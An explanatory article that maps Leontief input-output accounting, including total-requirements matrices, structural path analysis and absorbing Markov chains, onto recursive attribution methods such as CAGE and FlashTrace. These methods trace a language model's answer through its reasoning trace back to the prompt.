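# Tracing contributions through chains of intermediate computation with input-output accounting

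## What problem do economists and interpretability researchers share?

Economists use input-output accounting to work out how much of a finished good's value comes from labour and other resources, including those used several stages earlier. In language model research, attribution means scoring pieces of text by how much each contributed to something a model wrote. The two fields share a problem when a model writes intermediate steps before it answers, because the answer then depends on text the model itself produced, much as bread depends on flour that somebody first had to mill.

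### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes in the user's prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, treat each step as a classification problem in which the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary. This lets researchers apply scoring methods built for ordinary classifiers to generated text more or less unchanged.

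A model can draw on any token already in the text, whether the user typed it or the model generated it. Recent models rely on this heavily. Before answering, they write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text where they derive results, try alternatives or go back over earlier material. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the full text into input, reasoning and output tokens. They point out that reasoning tokens sometimes number in the thousands and can make up the vast majority of what a model generates.

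Most of what follows uses a toy example. Suppose a prompt states that an adult ticket costs $40 and that children pay half, and asks what two adults and one child pay. The model first writes that two adult tickets cost $80 and the child's ticket costs $20, then answers "$100". When it writes the answer, it has the prompt and both subtotals available, but it only needs to add the subtotals.

### Scoring a direct influence

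*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses a definition of influence that is common in the field. Earlier text influenced a passage if removing that text would substantially affect the model's generation of the passage. In practice, researchers remove the earlier text, keep the original passage fixed, and measure how far the passage's probability falls.

The most literal method is therefore to remove or mask a piece of text, run the model again and record the drop. Each deletion requires another run, so some methods delete random subsets of the text and fit a linear formula that predicts the effect of each piece.

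Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token inside the model, instead of deleting the token. This approximates the token's influence, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that it takes significant extra computation and memory. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to score a token's effect on a particular prediction, on the whole spread of predictions, or on the model's uncertainty.

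Attention methods take less computation because they use weights the model has already calculated. A standard language model contains many attention heads, components that assign weights to earlier tokens and pull information from them accordingly, and a researcher can read those weights as scores. These scores are often unreliable. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model has to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a match report. One head puts high weight on the three field-goal distances, while two others put high weight on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. The method Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose learns from a set of real deletions how much to rely on each head.

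Relevance propagation starts from the output and works backward through the model's internal layers, dividing the score at each component among its inputs until the score is assigned to tokens. The families of methods overlap. For example, *DeltaTrace* (2026) takes the drop in log-probability that masking produces, as a deletion method would, and distributes it over tokens by applying local rules backward through the model.

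Applied to a single generated token, all of these estimate the direct influence of each earlier token on it, with the rest of the text in place. Keeping the rest of the text in place can greatly affect the estimate. If we delete "children pay half" from the ticket prompt but leave the reasoning trace alone, the model can still add $80 to $20. The deleted rule therefore scores close to zero, even though the right answer without it would have been $120.

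Walker and Ewetz describe the usual way of explaining a longer output. Researchers score every token in it, set to zero any score that falls on generated text, and add up what remains for the prompt. The zeroed scores record how the answer depended on the reasoning. When the output includes a reasoning trace, they tend to make up most of the total, because reasoning tokens receive most of the credit, as Pan and colleagues found.

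*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that reason about images, gives an example of how badly direct attribution can mislead. The model's response depends on a police officer's cap in a photograph, and the evidence travels through words in the reasoning trace such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranks the cap 164th out of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path back through the trace raises it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raises it to 2nd. This is one picture, chosen to promote a method, so we can't infer much from it about how often such a large gap occurs. But it does show that the evidence can be spread over many weak paths, in which case even a careful reader who traces only the most obvious line of reasoning will miss it.

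### Wheat, flour and bread

Economists have the same problem with goods. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, illustrates it with four sales. A farmer sells wheat to a mill, the miller sells flour to a baker, the baker sells a loaf to a shop, and the shop sells it to a customer. The prices below are invented, and for simplicity the farmer buys nothing and everyone else buys only the previous stage's product.

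| Sale | Price | Cost of what the seller bought in | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer to miller (wheat) | $0.50 | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| Miller to baker (flour) | $0.90 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Baker to shop (loaf) | $2.40 | $0.90 | $1.50 |
| Shop to customer (loaf) | $3.00 | $2.40 | $0.60 |
| Total | $6.80 | $3.80 | $3.00 |

Wheat and flour are intermediates because one stage in the chain produces them and another uses them up to make a different product. The loaf is also an intermediate until the shop sells it. The customer's purchase is final demand, the output whose value the accounts are used to explain. Gross output is everything a stage produces, including whatever later stages use up. Value added is gross output minus the cost of intermediates, and according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), it represents the value of the labour and capital that went into production. Labour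 and capital are primary inputs because they enter the chain from outside. They enter at different stages. The baker's work, for example, enters at the third stage and accounts for a good part of the largest value added in the table.

Suppose the customer wants to know how much of the $3.00 goes back to the farm. The shop's books show $2.40 paid to a baker and $0.60 kept, but don't mention the farm. This is direct accounting, which traces the money only as far as the last intermediate, here the baker.

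Adding up the sales in everybody's books counts some contributions more than once. The four sales behind a $3.00 loaf come to $6.80, because the total includes the farmer's 50 cents four times, the miller's 40 cents three times, the baker's $1.50 twice, and the shop's 60 cents once. The earlier a contribution enters, the more often it is counted. The overcount is also large for a whole country. BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2019) gives American gross output in 2007 as $26.2 trillion, compared with a gross domestic product (GDP), which counts only sales to final users, of $14.5 trillion.

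The total comes out right if we count only each seller's value added, which is its sales minus what it paid for inputs. The four amounts then sum to exactly the $3.00 the customer paid, and the farm's part is 50 cents, or one sixth.

Tracing contributions is harder in a real economy than in this chain, where all the wheat ends up in one loaf. A real farm also sells to pasta makers, and its value added is a single figure covering both uses. To work out how much of that figure belongs to bread, an economist has to follow the wheat through every business that handles it. Some supply chains are also circular, since coal mines buy steel and steelworks buy coal. Wassily Leontief developed a way of doing this for a whole economy at Harvard in the early 1930s, as The Harvard Crimson (1973) reported when he won the Nobel Prize in economics for it. He compared the technique to a cooking recipe, though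 for an economy with hundreds of industries it is a matrix calculation.

### From the loaf to the prompt

Input-output accounting maps fairly directly onto language models. Sentences in the prompt are primary inputs, the reasoning trace consists of intermediates, and the answer is final demand. Some work on AI already uses parts of this vocabulary. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), a study of attribution in long conversations, calls the user's messages and the system's instructions "exogenous" and the model's own messages "endogenous", which are also economists' terms for what comes from outside a system and what arises within it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) lists reasoning tokens as "Intermediate Products". It puts the user's prompt under the same heading, but tracing an answer to its sources requires treating the prompt as an input from outside.

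Both accounting errors can also occur when attributing a model's answer. Direct attribution of the "$100" stops at the two subtotals, just as the shop's books stop at the baker. Adding up the credit from every stage counts some contributions more than once. Suppose we distribute one unit of credit for each generated token over the text before it. A trace and answer of 1,000 tokens then produce 1,000 units of credit. The rule that children pay half receives some when the model writes "$20", and its contribution is counted again as part of the "$20" that receives credit for the "$100". Several attribution methods from 2025 and 2026 deal with this using the same matrix calculation that economists use, although they were developed from different starting points.

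Economists can read the price of flour from an invoice, but interpretability researchers have to estimate the direct influence of one token on another. Deletion, gradients and attention can give different estimates for the same pair of tokens, and tracing the paths correctly doesn't correct a wrong estimate for a link.

Even when the trace is there to read, it helps to go back to the prompt, mostly because an auditor has to explain the trace too. Someone who learns that "$100" came from "$80" and "$20" still can't tell whether the model took the child discount from the prompt or assumed one. Pan and colleagues make this point about mathematical proofs and computer code, where the reader typically wants to find the part of the problem statement that dictated the result, and the derivation step just before it is little help. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list several uses for attribution, including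 checking whether a model's explanations of itself are faithful and supplying citations for its statements, and a citation that leads to the model's own paraphrase is of little use.

Tracing an output to its sources matters more when a model acts on someone's behalf. Tang and colleagues describe an airline's customer-service agent that tells a traveller, in turn 28 of a conversation, that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent based this claim on its judgement in turn 24 that the traveller was eligible. That judgement combined the health reason the traveller gave in turn 23 with an insurance field in a record from turn 9, which the agent had found through a series of lookups starting from the user ID in turn 3. Direct attribution gives its highest score to turn 27, which confirms that the booking was cancelled. That turn does not mention insurance, so an overseer who read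 it could not tell whether the traveller would really get the refund.

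## How does input-output accounting assign final value to primary inputs?

Leontief's method works for supply chains that branch and loop as well as for simple ones like the loaf's. It starts from a table of who sold how much to whom, turns the sales into proportions, and solves for all the industries at once.

### From sales to shares

Take an economy that has only coal mines and steelworks, with these made-up sales in millions of dollars:

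| | To coal mines | To steelworks | To final users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Steel | 20 | 0 | 180 | 200 |
| Value added | 80 | 140 | | 220 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 220 | |

The coal and steel rows show where each industry's output goes, and the columns show where its revenue goes. The steelworks take in 200, spend 60 on coal, and have 140 left for wages, profits and other payments to primary inputs. Final users pay a total of 220, which equals the total value added.

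An input-output coefficient is a buyer's spending on an input divided by the buyer's gross output. Steelworks spend 60/200 = 0.30 dollars on coal per dollar of steel, and mines spend 20/100 = 0.20 dollars on steel per dollar of coal. (Dividing by the seller's output instead gives the fraction of that output sold to the buyer.) Economists usually call the table of coefficients A and put sellers in the rows and buyers in the columns. Tracing a product back to its sources is easier with buyers in the rows, so let C be the economists' table and let A be its transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped. We call A the share matrix and its entries direct shares.

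Everything an industry produces goes either to other industries or to final users. In the example:

coal output = 0.30 × steel output + 40

steel output = 0.20 × coal output + 180

For any number of industries, let x be the list of gross outputs and d the list of final demands. The equations become

x = Cx + d

where Cx is the output that industries use up as inputs. Stachurski and Sargent (2022), in *Economic Networks*, point out that up to here there are only accounting identities and definitions. Economists add an assumption when they hold C fixed and ask what a different d would require, or which part of x belongs to which part of d. They then have to suppose that an industry uses inputs in the same proportions whatever the order is and whoever placed it.

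### Adding up the rounds of suppliers

Suppose final users want another $10 million of steel. The steelworks need $3 million of coal to make it. The mines need $0.6 million of steel to dig that coal, the steelworks need $0.18 million of coal to make that steel, and so on. The amounts shrink quickly, and the totals settle at about $10.64 million of steel and $3.19 million of coal.

Multiplying a list of outputs by C gives the inputs that those outputs use directly. The order itself is d, its direct inputs are Cd, the inputs to those inputs are C²d, and the total is

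x = d + Cd + C²d + C³d + ... = (I + C + C² + C³ + ...)d

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. Each term is one round of suppliers. Bartolucci, Caccioli and colleagues (2020), in *Inversion-free Leontief inverse*, read the series in this way, with the kth power of the matrix carrying the kth-order effects of a rise in demand.

Nobody has to compute infinitely many rounds. Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by C moves every term one place along, so CS = C + C² + C³ + ..., which is S without its first term. That gives CS = S − I, or (I − C)S = I, and therefore

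S = (I − C)⁻¹

This is the matrix version of the school formula 1 + a + a² + ... = 1/(1 − a). The same inverse comes from rearranging x = Cx + d into (I − C)x = d. Economists call it the Leontief inverse or the total-requirements matrix, and *Measuring the Input Rank in Global Supply Networks* (2020) gives both names. For coal and steel it is:

| Output needed, in dollars | Per dollar of coal delivered | Per dollar of steel delivered |
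|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1.064 | 0.319 |
| Steel | 0.213 | 1.064 |

Steelworks spend 30 cents on coal per dollar of steel, but delivering a dollar of steel to a final user takes nearly 32 cents of coal, because the mines use steel too. An industry can also use its own output. In a toy example from Bartolucci and colleagues, refineries use 0.28 units of crude oil per unit of refined oil, but oil fields also use some crude and refineries use some refined oil. Inverting the example's matrix includes this indirect use and gives a total of about 0.30 units of crude per unit of refined oil.

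Real economies have many more loops. Stachurski and Sargent applied a random set of demand changes to the US economy of 2019, divided into 15 sectors, and followed the effects round by round. By the fourth round, the pattern of activity across sectors had settled, and each later round was close to a scaled-down copy of the one before. Manufacturing was the most active sector, and finance and professional services were also very active. Other random changes led to the same pattern, because after enough rounds it depends on the matrix and hardly at all on the initial changes in demand.

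### Why the value added sums to final demand

The total-requirements matrix gives each industry's output, which includes the value of inputs bought from suppliers. For example, the $3.19 million of coal behind the steel order includes the cost of the steel that the mines bought. To find the value added by primary inputs, we multiply each industry's output by its value added per dollar of output, which is 0.80 for coal and 0.70 for steel. This assigns $2.55 million to mining and $7.45 million to steelmaking, which add up to the $10 million that the final users paid.

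They always will. Let **1** be a list of ones, so that **1**ᵀd is total final demand. Let v list each industry's value added per dollar of output. An industry's column in C adds up to what it spends on inputs per dollar, so

vᵀ = **1**ᵀ − **1**ᵀC = **1**ᵀ(I − C)

The value added behind final demand d is vᵀx, and x = (I − C)⁻¹d, so

vᵀx = **1**ᵀ(I − C)(I − C)⁻¹d = **1**ᵀd

The two matrices cancel and leave total final demand, because each dollar spent in one round either stays with the seller as value added or becomes a purchase in the next round. If we stop after n rounds of suppliers, the value added so far is **1**ᵀd − **1**ᵀCⁿ⁺¹d, where the subtracted term is the next round of purchases. In the steel example, stopping after the third round of suppliers leaves $36,000 of the $10 million unassigned.

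To trace labour and capital separately, an economist can split each industry's value added between them and apply the same inverse to each part. The totals still sum to final demand if the parts sum to v. If the accounts omit an input, such as imports, the totals fall short of final demand by the amount paid for it.

The proof requires only that each industry's shares, including value added, sum to one and that the inverse exists. Invented coefficients that meet these conditions would still give totals that match final demand exactly, so accounting for 100% of final demand checks the arithmetic but not the quality of the data.

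### When the sum exists

The series converges only if the rounds shrink toward zero, which depends on the eigenvalues of C. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix scales some list of numbers without changing the proportions within it, and the spectral radius is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. If the spectral radius of C is below 1, then I − C has an inverse and the series sums to that inverse, a result that Stachurski and Sargent call the Neumann series lemma. The inverse has no negative entries because no term in the series has any. For coal and steel, the spectral radius is √0.06, or about 0.24.

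Economists can usually tell that a set of accounts meets this condition without computing eigenvalues. Stachurski and Sargent show that it holds whenever every industry has positive value added, because the spectral radius can't exceed the largest fraction of revenue that any industry spends on intermediates. The condition can also hold when an industry has no value added, as long as its suppliers, or their suppliers, have some. It fails when a group of industries buys only from its own members and none of them adds any value, because money that enters the group then circulates forever.

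David Hawkins and Herbert Simon found an equivalent test in 1949. I − C has an inverse with no negative entries exactly when its top-left entry, its top-left two-by-two block, and so on up to the whole matrix all have positive determinants. In the coal and steel economy, the determinants are 1 and 1 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.94. The product 0.30 × 0.20 is the amount of coal used, through steel, to produce a dollar of coal, so the test is whether the economy uses less coal than it makes.

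Suppose instead that a dollar of coal took $1.25 of steel and a dollar of steel took $0.90 of coal. Producing a dollar of coal would then use up $1.125 of coal. The second determinant is −0.125, so the economy fails the test. I − C still has an inverse, but every entry is negative, and delivering a dollar of steel supposedly requires −$7.20 of coal. A computer will return this inverse without an error message, so it's worth checking the condition first.

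A chain with no loops always satisfies the Hawkins–Simon condition. If we number its nodes so that each takes only from lower-numbered ones, A has zeros on and above the diagonal, so all its eigenvalues are zero and every Hawkins–Simon determinant equals 1. The series also has finitely many nonzero terms. Each multiplication by A moves one link further back, and with n nodes no path has more than n − 1 links, so Aⁿ is zero. A reasoning trace is a chain of this kind, since each token draws only on earlier ones. By contrast, Stachurski and Sargent found that in the 15-sector US economy every sector supplies every other, directly or through intermediaries.

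Loops can also cause measurement errors to bias the results. Bartolucci and colleagues cite a result by Simonovits that if the coefficients contain independent errors, the inverse is on average too large or, at best, correct. A path that goes around a loop uses the same coefficient more than once, and the average of a squared number is larger than the square of its average. In a chain without loops, no path uses a coefficient twice, so independent errors that average zero cancel over many estimates, although any single estimate can still be far off.

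### The tables that BEA publishes

BEA does this calculation for the American economy and publishes the results. Its direct requirements table gives the inputs that an industry buys to produce a dollar of output, and its total requirements tables add the indirect purchases. In BEA's example of a car, the indirect purchases include the aluminium in the frame and engine and the electricity used to make the aluminium.

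The real tables need an additional step because industries and products don't match one to one. A dairy farm may sell beef as well as milk, and the beef competes with beef from cattle ranches. BEA's *Mathematical Derivation of the Total Requirements Tables for Input-Output Analysis* (2017) therefore uses two matrices. B contains the amount of each commodity that an industry uses per dollar of its output. D contains the fraction of each commodity that each industry produces. If q is the output of commodities, g the output of industries and e final demand for commodities, then

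q = Bg + e and g = Dq

Substituting the second equation into the first gives q = (I − BD)⁻¹e, which has the same form as before with BD in place of C. The matrix (I − BD)⁻¹ is the commodity-by-commodity table. BEA also publishes an industry-by-industry table, (I − DB)⁻¹, and an industry-by-commodity table, D(I − BD)⁻¹. The industry-by-commodity table gives the output each industry must produce per dollar of a commodity delivered to final users.

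BEA also has to decide which of a farm's inputs went into beef and which into milk, and the farm's accounts may not separate them. If a side product needs very different inputs from the main one, BEA moves the side product and its inputs to the industry that mainly makes that product. For the remaining side products, it assumes that an industry uses the same mix of inputs for everything it makes. The published totals therefore depend partly on a convention about businesses that make more than one product.

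In an older BEA table, *Table 4.—Commodity-by-Commodity*, delivering a dollar of livestock products to final users requires about $1.21 of livestock output, which includes livestock that farmers use to raise more livestock. Delivering a dollar of ordnance requires $0.00062 of livestock output. Many indirect sales could explain this small amount, since it's hard to think of a direct sale from a ranch to an arms factory that would.

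BEA offers estimates for 15, 71, 138 or 402 industry groups, though the 402-group estimates are mostly limited to years ending in 2 or 7. The total requirements tables all measure output, so finding how much of a product's price went to labour requires multiplying each industry's figure by labour's share of that industry's output.

### A five-node example

A chain with two primary inputs, two intermediates and one final good is small enough to work through by hand. The primary inputs p1 and p2 could be two kinds of labour or two sentences in a prompt. The intermediates r1 and r2 could be semi-finished goods or steps in a reasoning trace, and y is the final good or the answer. Each row of the table gives one node's direct shares.

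| | from p1 | from p2 | from r1 | from r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| r2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Every row adds up to one. The final good gets none of its value directly from p1 and only a tenth from p2, so direct accounting attributes the other 90% to the intermediates. If we deleted the intermediates, p2 would get all of the credit.

Because there are no loops, we can work forward from the primary inputs. All of r1 comes from primary inputs, 0.8 from p1 and 0.2 from p2. Half of r2 comes from r1, which brings 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from p1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from p2. With its direct shares of 0.1 and 0.4, r2 comes to 0.5 from each. Then for y:

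share of p1 = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54

share of p2 = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.46

So p1 is the larger source of the final good, although it has no direct share in it.

The matrix series gives the same result by working backward from y. Economists usually keep primary inputs outside the matrix, in separate rows for value added. We can equally include them as nodes that take nothing from anyone, which makes A a five-by-five matrix with two empty rows. The y row of each term in I + A + A² + A³ is then:

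| | p1 | p2 | r1 | r2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (y itself) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A (one link back) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A² (two links back) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| A³ (three links back) | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |

One link back, most of the value is still in the intermediates r1 and r2. Two links back, 0.30 is in r1 again, this time because r2 used r1. After three links, no value remains in the intermediates, and A⁴ is zero. The bottom row is the y row of (I − A)⁻¹.

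For 100 of final output, p1 therefore contributes 54 and p2 contributes 46. The intermediates r1 and r2 must each produce 60, with r1 supplying 30 directly to y and 30 to r2. These gross outputs overlap with the primary contributions, so they shouldn't be added to the 54 and 46.

### Listing the paths

A total share of 0.54 doesn't show how the value got from p1 to y. To find out, economists expand the series again and look at the individual paths, a method they call structural path analysis. In *Structural path decomposition*, Wood and Lenzen (2009) describe the basic idea as unravelling the Leontief inverse, and trace the series expansion to a 1950 paper by Waugh. They credit the method itself to Defourny and Thorbecke (1984), in *Structural Path Analysis and Multiplier Decomposition within a Social Accounting Matrix Framework*.

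The size of a path is the product of the direct shares along it. Seven paths lead back from y in the example:

| Path, from source to final good | Calculation | Share of y |
|---|---|---|
| p1 → r1 → y | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| p1 → r1 → r2 → y | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| p2 → r2 → y | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| p2 → y | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| p1 → r2 → y | 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.06 |
| p2 → r1 → y | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |
| p2 → r1 → r2 → y | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.06 |

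The three largest paths cover 72% of the value. The largest path from p1 ties with the largest path from p2, so comparing only those two would suggest that the inputs matter equally. The inputs differ because p1 has a second path just as large. The police officer's cap in the study by Yuan and colleagues moved up the ranking for a similar reason.

An economy with loops has infinitely many paths, and even without loops the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. Analysts therefore search for the largest paths and leave out the rest. Open Risk Manual's *Structural Path Analysis* describes the purpose as extracting and ranking the chains with the greatest environmental impact, which is one of the method's main uses today. An analyst might find, for example, that much of a product's carbon footprint comes through a single electricity supplier. Wood and Lenzen also list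 applications to international trade and to food webs, where the nodes are species or groups of species.

A ranked list of the ten largest paths can be accurate and still omit much of the total, as when a thousand small paths carry half of it. The matrix inverse gives the full total without listing any paths, so an analyst can compare it with the sum of the listed paths to see how much the list omits. The method for tracing value chains in Kammerath (2026) includes this check, measuring how much of the total the selected paths cover.

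Definitions of the method vary somewhat between fields. *Critical Analysis of the Path-Exchange Method for Hybrid Life-Cycle Assessment* (Weinold and Majeau-Bettez, 2026) separates the method's economic meaning from its environmental one. The seven-path table uses the simplest definition, in which each path is one part of the series.

### A random walk back from the final good

The shares can also be read as probabilities in a random walk that starts at y. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's sources, with that node's direct shares as the probabilities, and it stops when it reaches a primary input. From y, it goes to r2 with probability 0.6, to r1 with probability 0.3 and to p2 with probability 0.1. The probability of a route is the product of the shares along it, which is the size of the path in the table above. The probabilities of the routes that end at p1 add up to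 0.54, and those of the routes that end at p2 add up to 0.46.

With money, this amounts to picking a random cent from the price of a loaf and finding out who kept it. The shop either kept the cent or passed it to the baker, who either kept it or passed it to the miller, and so on until somebody kept it. The probability that the farmer kept it is the farmer's share of the price.

Mathematicians call this an absorbing Markov chain. "Absorbing" means that the walk can't leave certain states once it enters them, and "Markov" means that each step depends only on where the walk is now. Kostoska, Stojkoski and Kocarev (2020), in *On the structure of the world economy*, credit Robert Solow with first linking such chains to Leontief's model in 1952. They apply the idea to a database covering 56 industries in 43 countries and the rest of the world. In their backward chain, the walk moves from an industry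 to one of its suppliers with a probability equal to the input coefficient, and stops with a probability equal to value added as a share of the industry's output.

The textbook formula for such a chain contains the same inverse. Let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving between intermediate states, and R the matrix of probabilities of moving from them to absorbing states. In the five-node example, Q covers moves among r1, r2 and y, and R covers moves from these to p1 and p2. Riane and David (2023), in *Input-Output Analysis*, give the standard results that N = (I − Q)⁻¹ contains the expected number of visits to each state and NR contains the probabilities of ending in each absorbing state. The y row of N is 0.6 for r1, 0.6 for r2 and 1 for y, and the y row of NR is 0.54 for p1 and 0.46 for p2.

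This gives the total-requirements matrix a second meaning. Its entry for r1 is the expected number of times that a walk from y visits r1. With no loops, a walk can visit a node at most once, so 0.6 is the probability that it passes through r1. The expected number can exceed one if there are loops. A walk that starts at the steelworks visits the steelworks 1.064 times on average, because it sometimes goes to a coal mine and comes back.

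Each row of N sums to the average number of steps before a walk from that starting point stops. For walks starting at y, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.2. Of these walks, 10% stop after one step, 60% after two and 30% after three, which also averages 2.2. Kostoska and colleagues use the average and variance of the number of steps to measure the length of a production chain.

Simulated walks can also estimate shares without inverting a matrix or listing paths. Ten thousand walks from y would put p1's share at about 54%, with a standard error of half a percentage point. The number of walks needed for that precision doesn't depend on the number of nodes, although longer chains make each walk take longer.

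The walk also makes it easier to see that the calculation assumes r1 is the same 80:20 mixture of p1 and p2 for both of its customers, y and r2. A walk that arrives at r1 goes on to p1 with probability 0.8, whether it came directly from y or through r2. This assumption is natural for flour from a single sack, but less obviously right for a paragraph of reasoning, because one later step might use only the part that came from p1 and another only the part that came from p2.

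## How do recursive methods trace an answer back through reasoning tokens?

Before presenting their own method, Pan and colleagues ran a pilot study of what ordinary attribution does when a model writes out its reasoning. They used a task from RULER, a benchmark for long prompts, that scatters a chain of assignments through irrelevant text. One line sets a variable to a value, another sets a second variable equal to the first, and so on, and the model has to follow the chain. Qwen-3 8B, a fairly small open-weight model, answered correctly both times, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

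They then attributed the answer to the text before it. When the model answered directly, about 80% of the credit fell on generated text. When it reasoned first, this rose to over 90%, and the prompt's share fell from 19% to 7%. (With no reasoning to credit in the direct condition, the 80% presumably fell on earlier words of the answer.)

Pan and colleagues also measured recovery, the share of tokens from the relevant assignments that ranked in the top 10% of prompt tokens by credit. Recovery fell from 26% to 9% once the model reasoned aloud. A random ranking would recover 10% on average, so the scores had become useless for finding the source. Because the ranking left out generated tokens, the drop shows that the order within the prompt got worse too.

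All of this comes from a single example, and it isn't quite clear which method produced the recovery figures, because Pan and colleagues name a relevance propagation method in the main text and a deletion method in the appendix. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, but other researchers have found the same effect elsewhere. Tang and colleagues call it "provenance collapse". In their agent conversations, attributing a claim in one pass found 11% to 38% of the original sources, while recursive attribution found 82% to 94%.

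### CAGE: the whole matrix at once

The method closest to Leontief's is CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations, by Walker and Ewetz. It needs a base method that scores direct influence, such as deletion or gradients, and then works as follows:

1. Score each generated token against everything before it, and keep the scores on generated text, which the usual procedure sets to zero.
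2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that it adds up to 1. This gives the share matrix A. Prompt tokens have no sources, so their rows contain only zeros.
4. Compute A(I − A)⁻¹ and read off the prompt's entries in the row for the answer.

The last step is the total-requirements matrix with the identity matrix taken away, because

A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

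The identity matrix stands for the delivered good, which isn't one of its own sources. For the five-node example, CAGE therefore gives 0.54 to p1 and 0.46 to p2, the same as the economists' calculation. If the answer has several tokens, Walker and Ewetz add those tokens' rows together.

In their experiments the nodes are mostly sentences, since scoring every pair of tokens takes a lot of compute. They delete whole sentences where the base method allows it, and otherwise average the token scores over each pair of sentences. With averaging, a 40-token prompt sentence needs twice the total influence of a 20-token one to get the same score.

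Anyone who implements CAGE should use the inverse, which is equation 4 in the paper. Equation 3 is meant to give the same result for a single answer token y, but as printed it is

a = A_y + Σ A_yi A_i

where A_y is the answer's row of direct shares and the sum runs over the earlier nodes i. Read literally, this covers paths of one or two links and then stops. In the five-node example it gives 0.30 to p1 and 0.40 to p2 and leaves 0.30 unassigned, although Walker and Ewetz state that the prompt's shares sum to 1.

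The formula does work if we go through the nodes from latest to earliest and update the answer's shares as we go. We first pass back r2's 0.60, which raises r1's share from 0.30 to 0.60. Passing back r1's 0.60 then gives 0.54 and 0.46. Walker and Ewetz probably intended this, since their equation 2 describes this kind of update for one node.

Steps 2 and 3 keep the sum from growing too large and credit from cancelling. A trace has no loops, so the sum always exists, but it can be huge. Suppose each of 100 sentences had a score of 0.1 on every later one. The total from the first sentence to the last would be over 1,100 because there are so many paths between them. When rows sum to 1, no total can exceed 1. Walker and Ewetz show an example in which skipping the normalisation inflates the credit of one generated sentence until everything else disappears from the plot. With negative scores, the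 sign can flip from link to link, and credit then cancels. In tests on 100 questions, dropping either step mostly made the scores less accurate.

Both steps also discard information. Clipping removes any text that made the model less likely to write what it did, so CAGE can't show that a prompt sentence counted against the answer. Normalising removes scale, so a generated sentence that hardly depended on anything in particular distributes as much credit as one that depended heavily on a single line of the prompt.

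Another of their examples is harder to interpret. A model copies out three of the five facts in its prompt, and Walker and Ewetz ask which prompt sentences explain the second and third items on its list. Direct attribution and CAGE both credit sentences 3 and 5, which those items copy. CAGE also credits sentence 2, which the model copied first. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model kept track of what it had already used. That may be right, but CAGE would credit sentence 2 for anything the later items took from the first, even if they copied only its layout.

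### FlashTrace: one hop at a time

CAGE requires a full row of scores for every generated sentence or token, which is slow for long traces. Pan and colleagues (ICML 2026) note that a classic gradient method can take over ten hours to explain a single 5,000-token generation. Their method, FlashTrace, saves time by scoring a whole span of text at once.

Inside a model, each token has a vector at each layer, a list of several thousand numbers. Attention builds a token's new vector partly from contributions by earlier tokens. Each contribution is an attention weight multiplied by a vector that depends only on the source. To score a source, FlashTrace takes its contribution z out of the new vector y and checks how much shorter y becomes:

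score = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖)

Here ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values in y. FlashTrace adds the vectors of all the tokens in a span to make a single target, and adds each source's contributions in the same way. The source vector is the same whichever token attends to it, so FlashTrace can add the attention weights first and do the slow multiplication once per source. In a test with a 5,000-token target, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and the next fastest method took over 38 minutes.

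It then works backward:

1. Attribute the answer to everything before it. Some credit goes to the prompt, and a fraction ρ₀ goes to reasoning tokens.
2. Make the reasoning tokens the new target, each weighted by the credit it has just received, and attribute them. Some of this credit goes to the prompt, and a fraction ρ₁ goes to earlier reasoning.
3. Repeat for K hops, then add up the prompt's scores, multiplying the scores from each hop by the fraction of credit that was still unexplained when the hop began.

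If w⁰, w¹ and w² are the prompt's scores from the successive passes, the total is

w = w⁰ + ρ₀w¹ + ρ₀ρ₁w² + ...

After K hops (K = 1 by default), a fraction ρ₀ρ₁...ρ_K of the credit is still on the reasoning tokens. FlashTrace also loses the credit that falls on earlier answer tokens, because the published procedure counts them as neither prompt nor reasoning.

With exact shares, this recursion would compute the same series as CAGE, one term at a time. The exact calculation is linear, so tracing r1 and r2 together gives the same result as tracing each separately and taking the weighted average. FlashTrace can give a different result because it adds the vectors before scoring them, and the length of the combined vector can differ from the total of the individual lengths.

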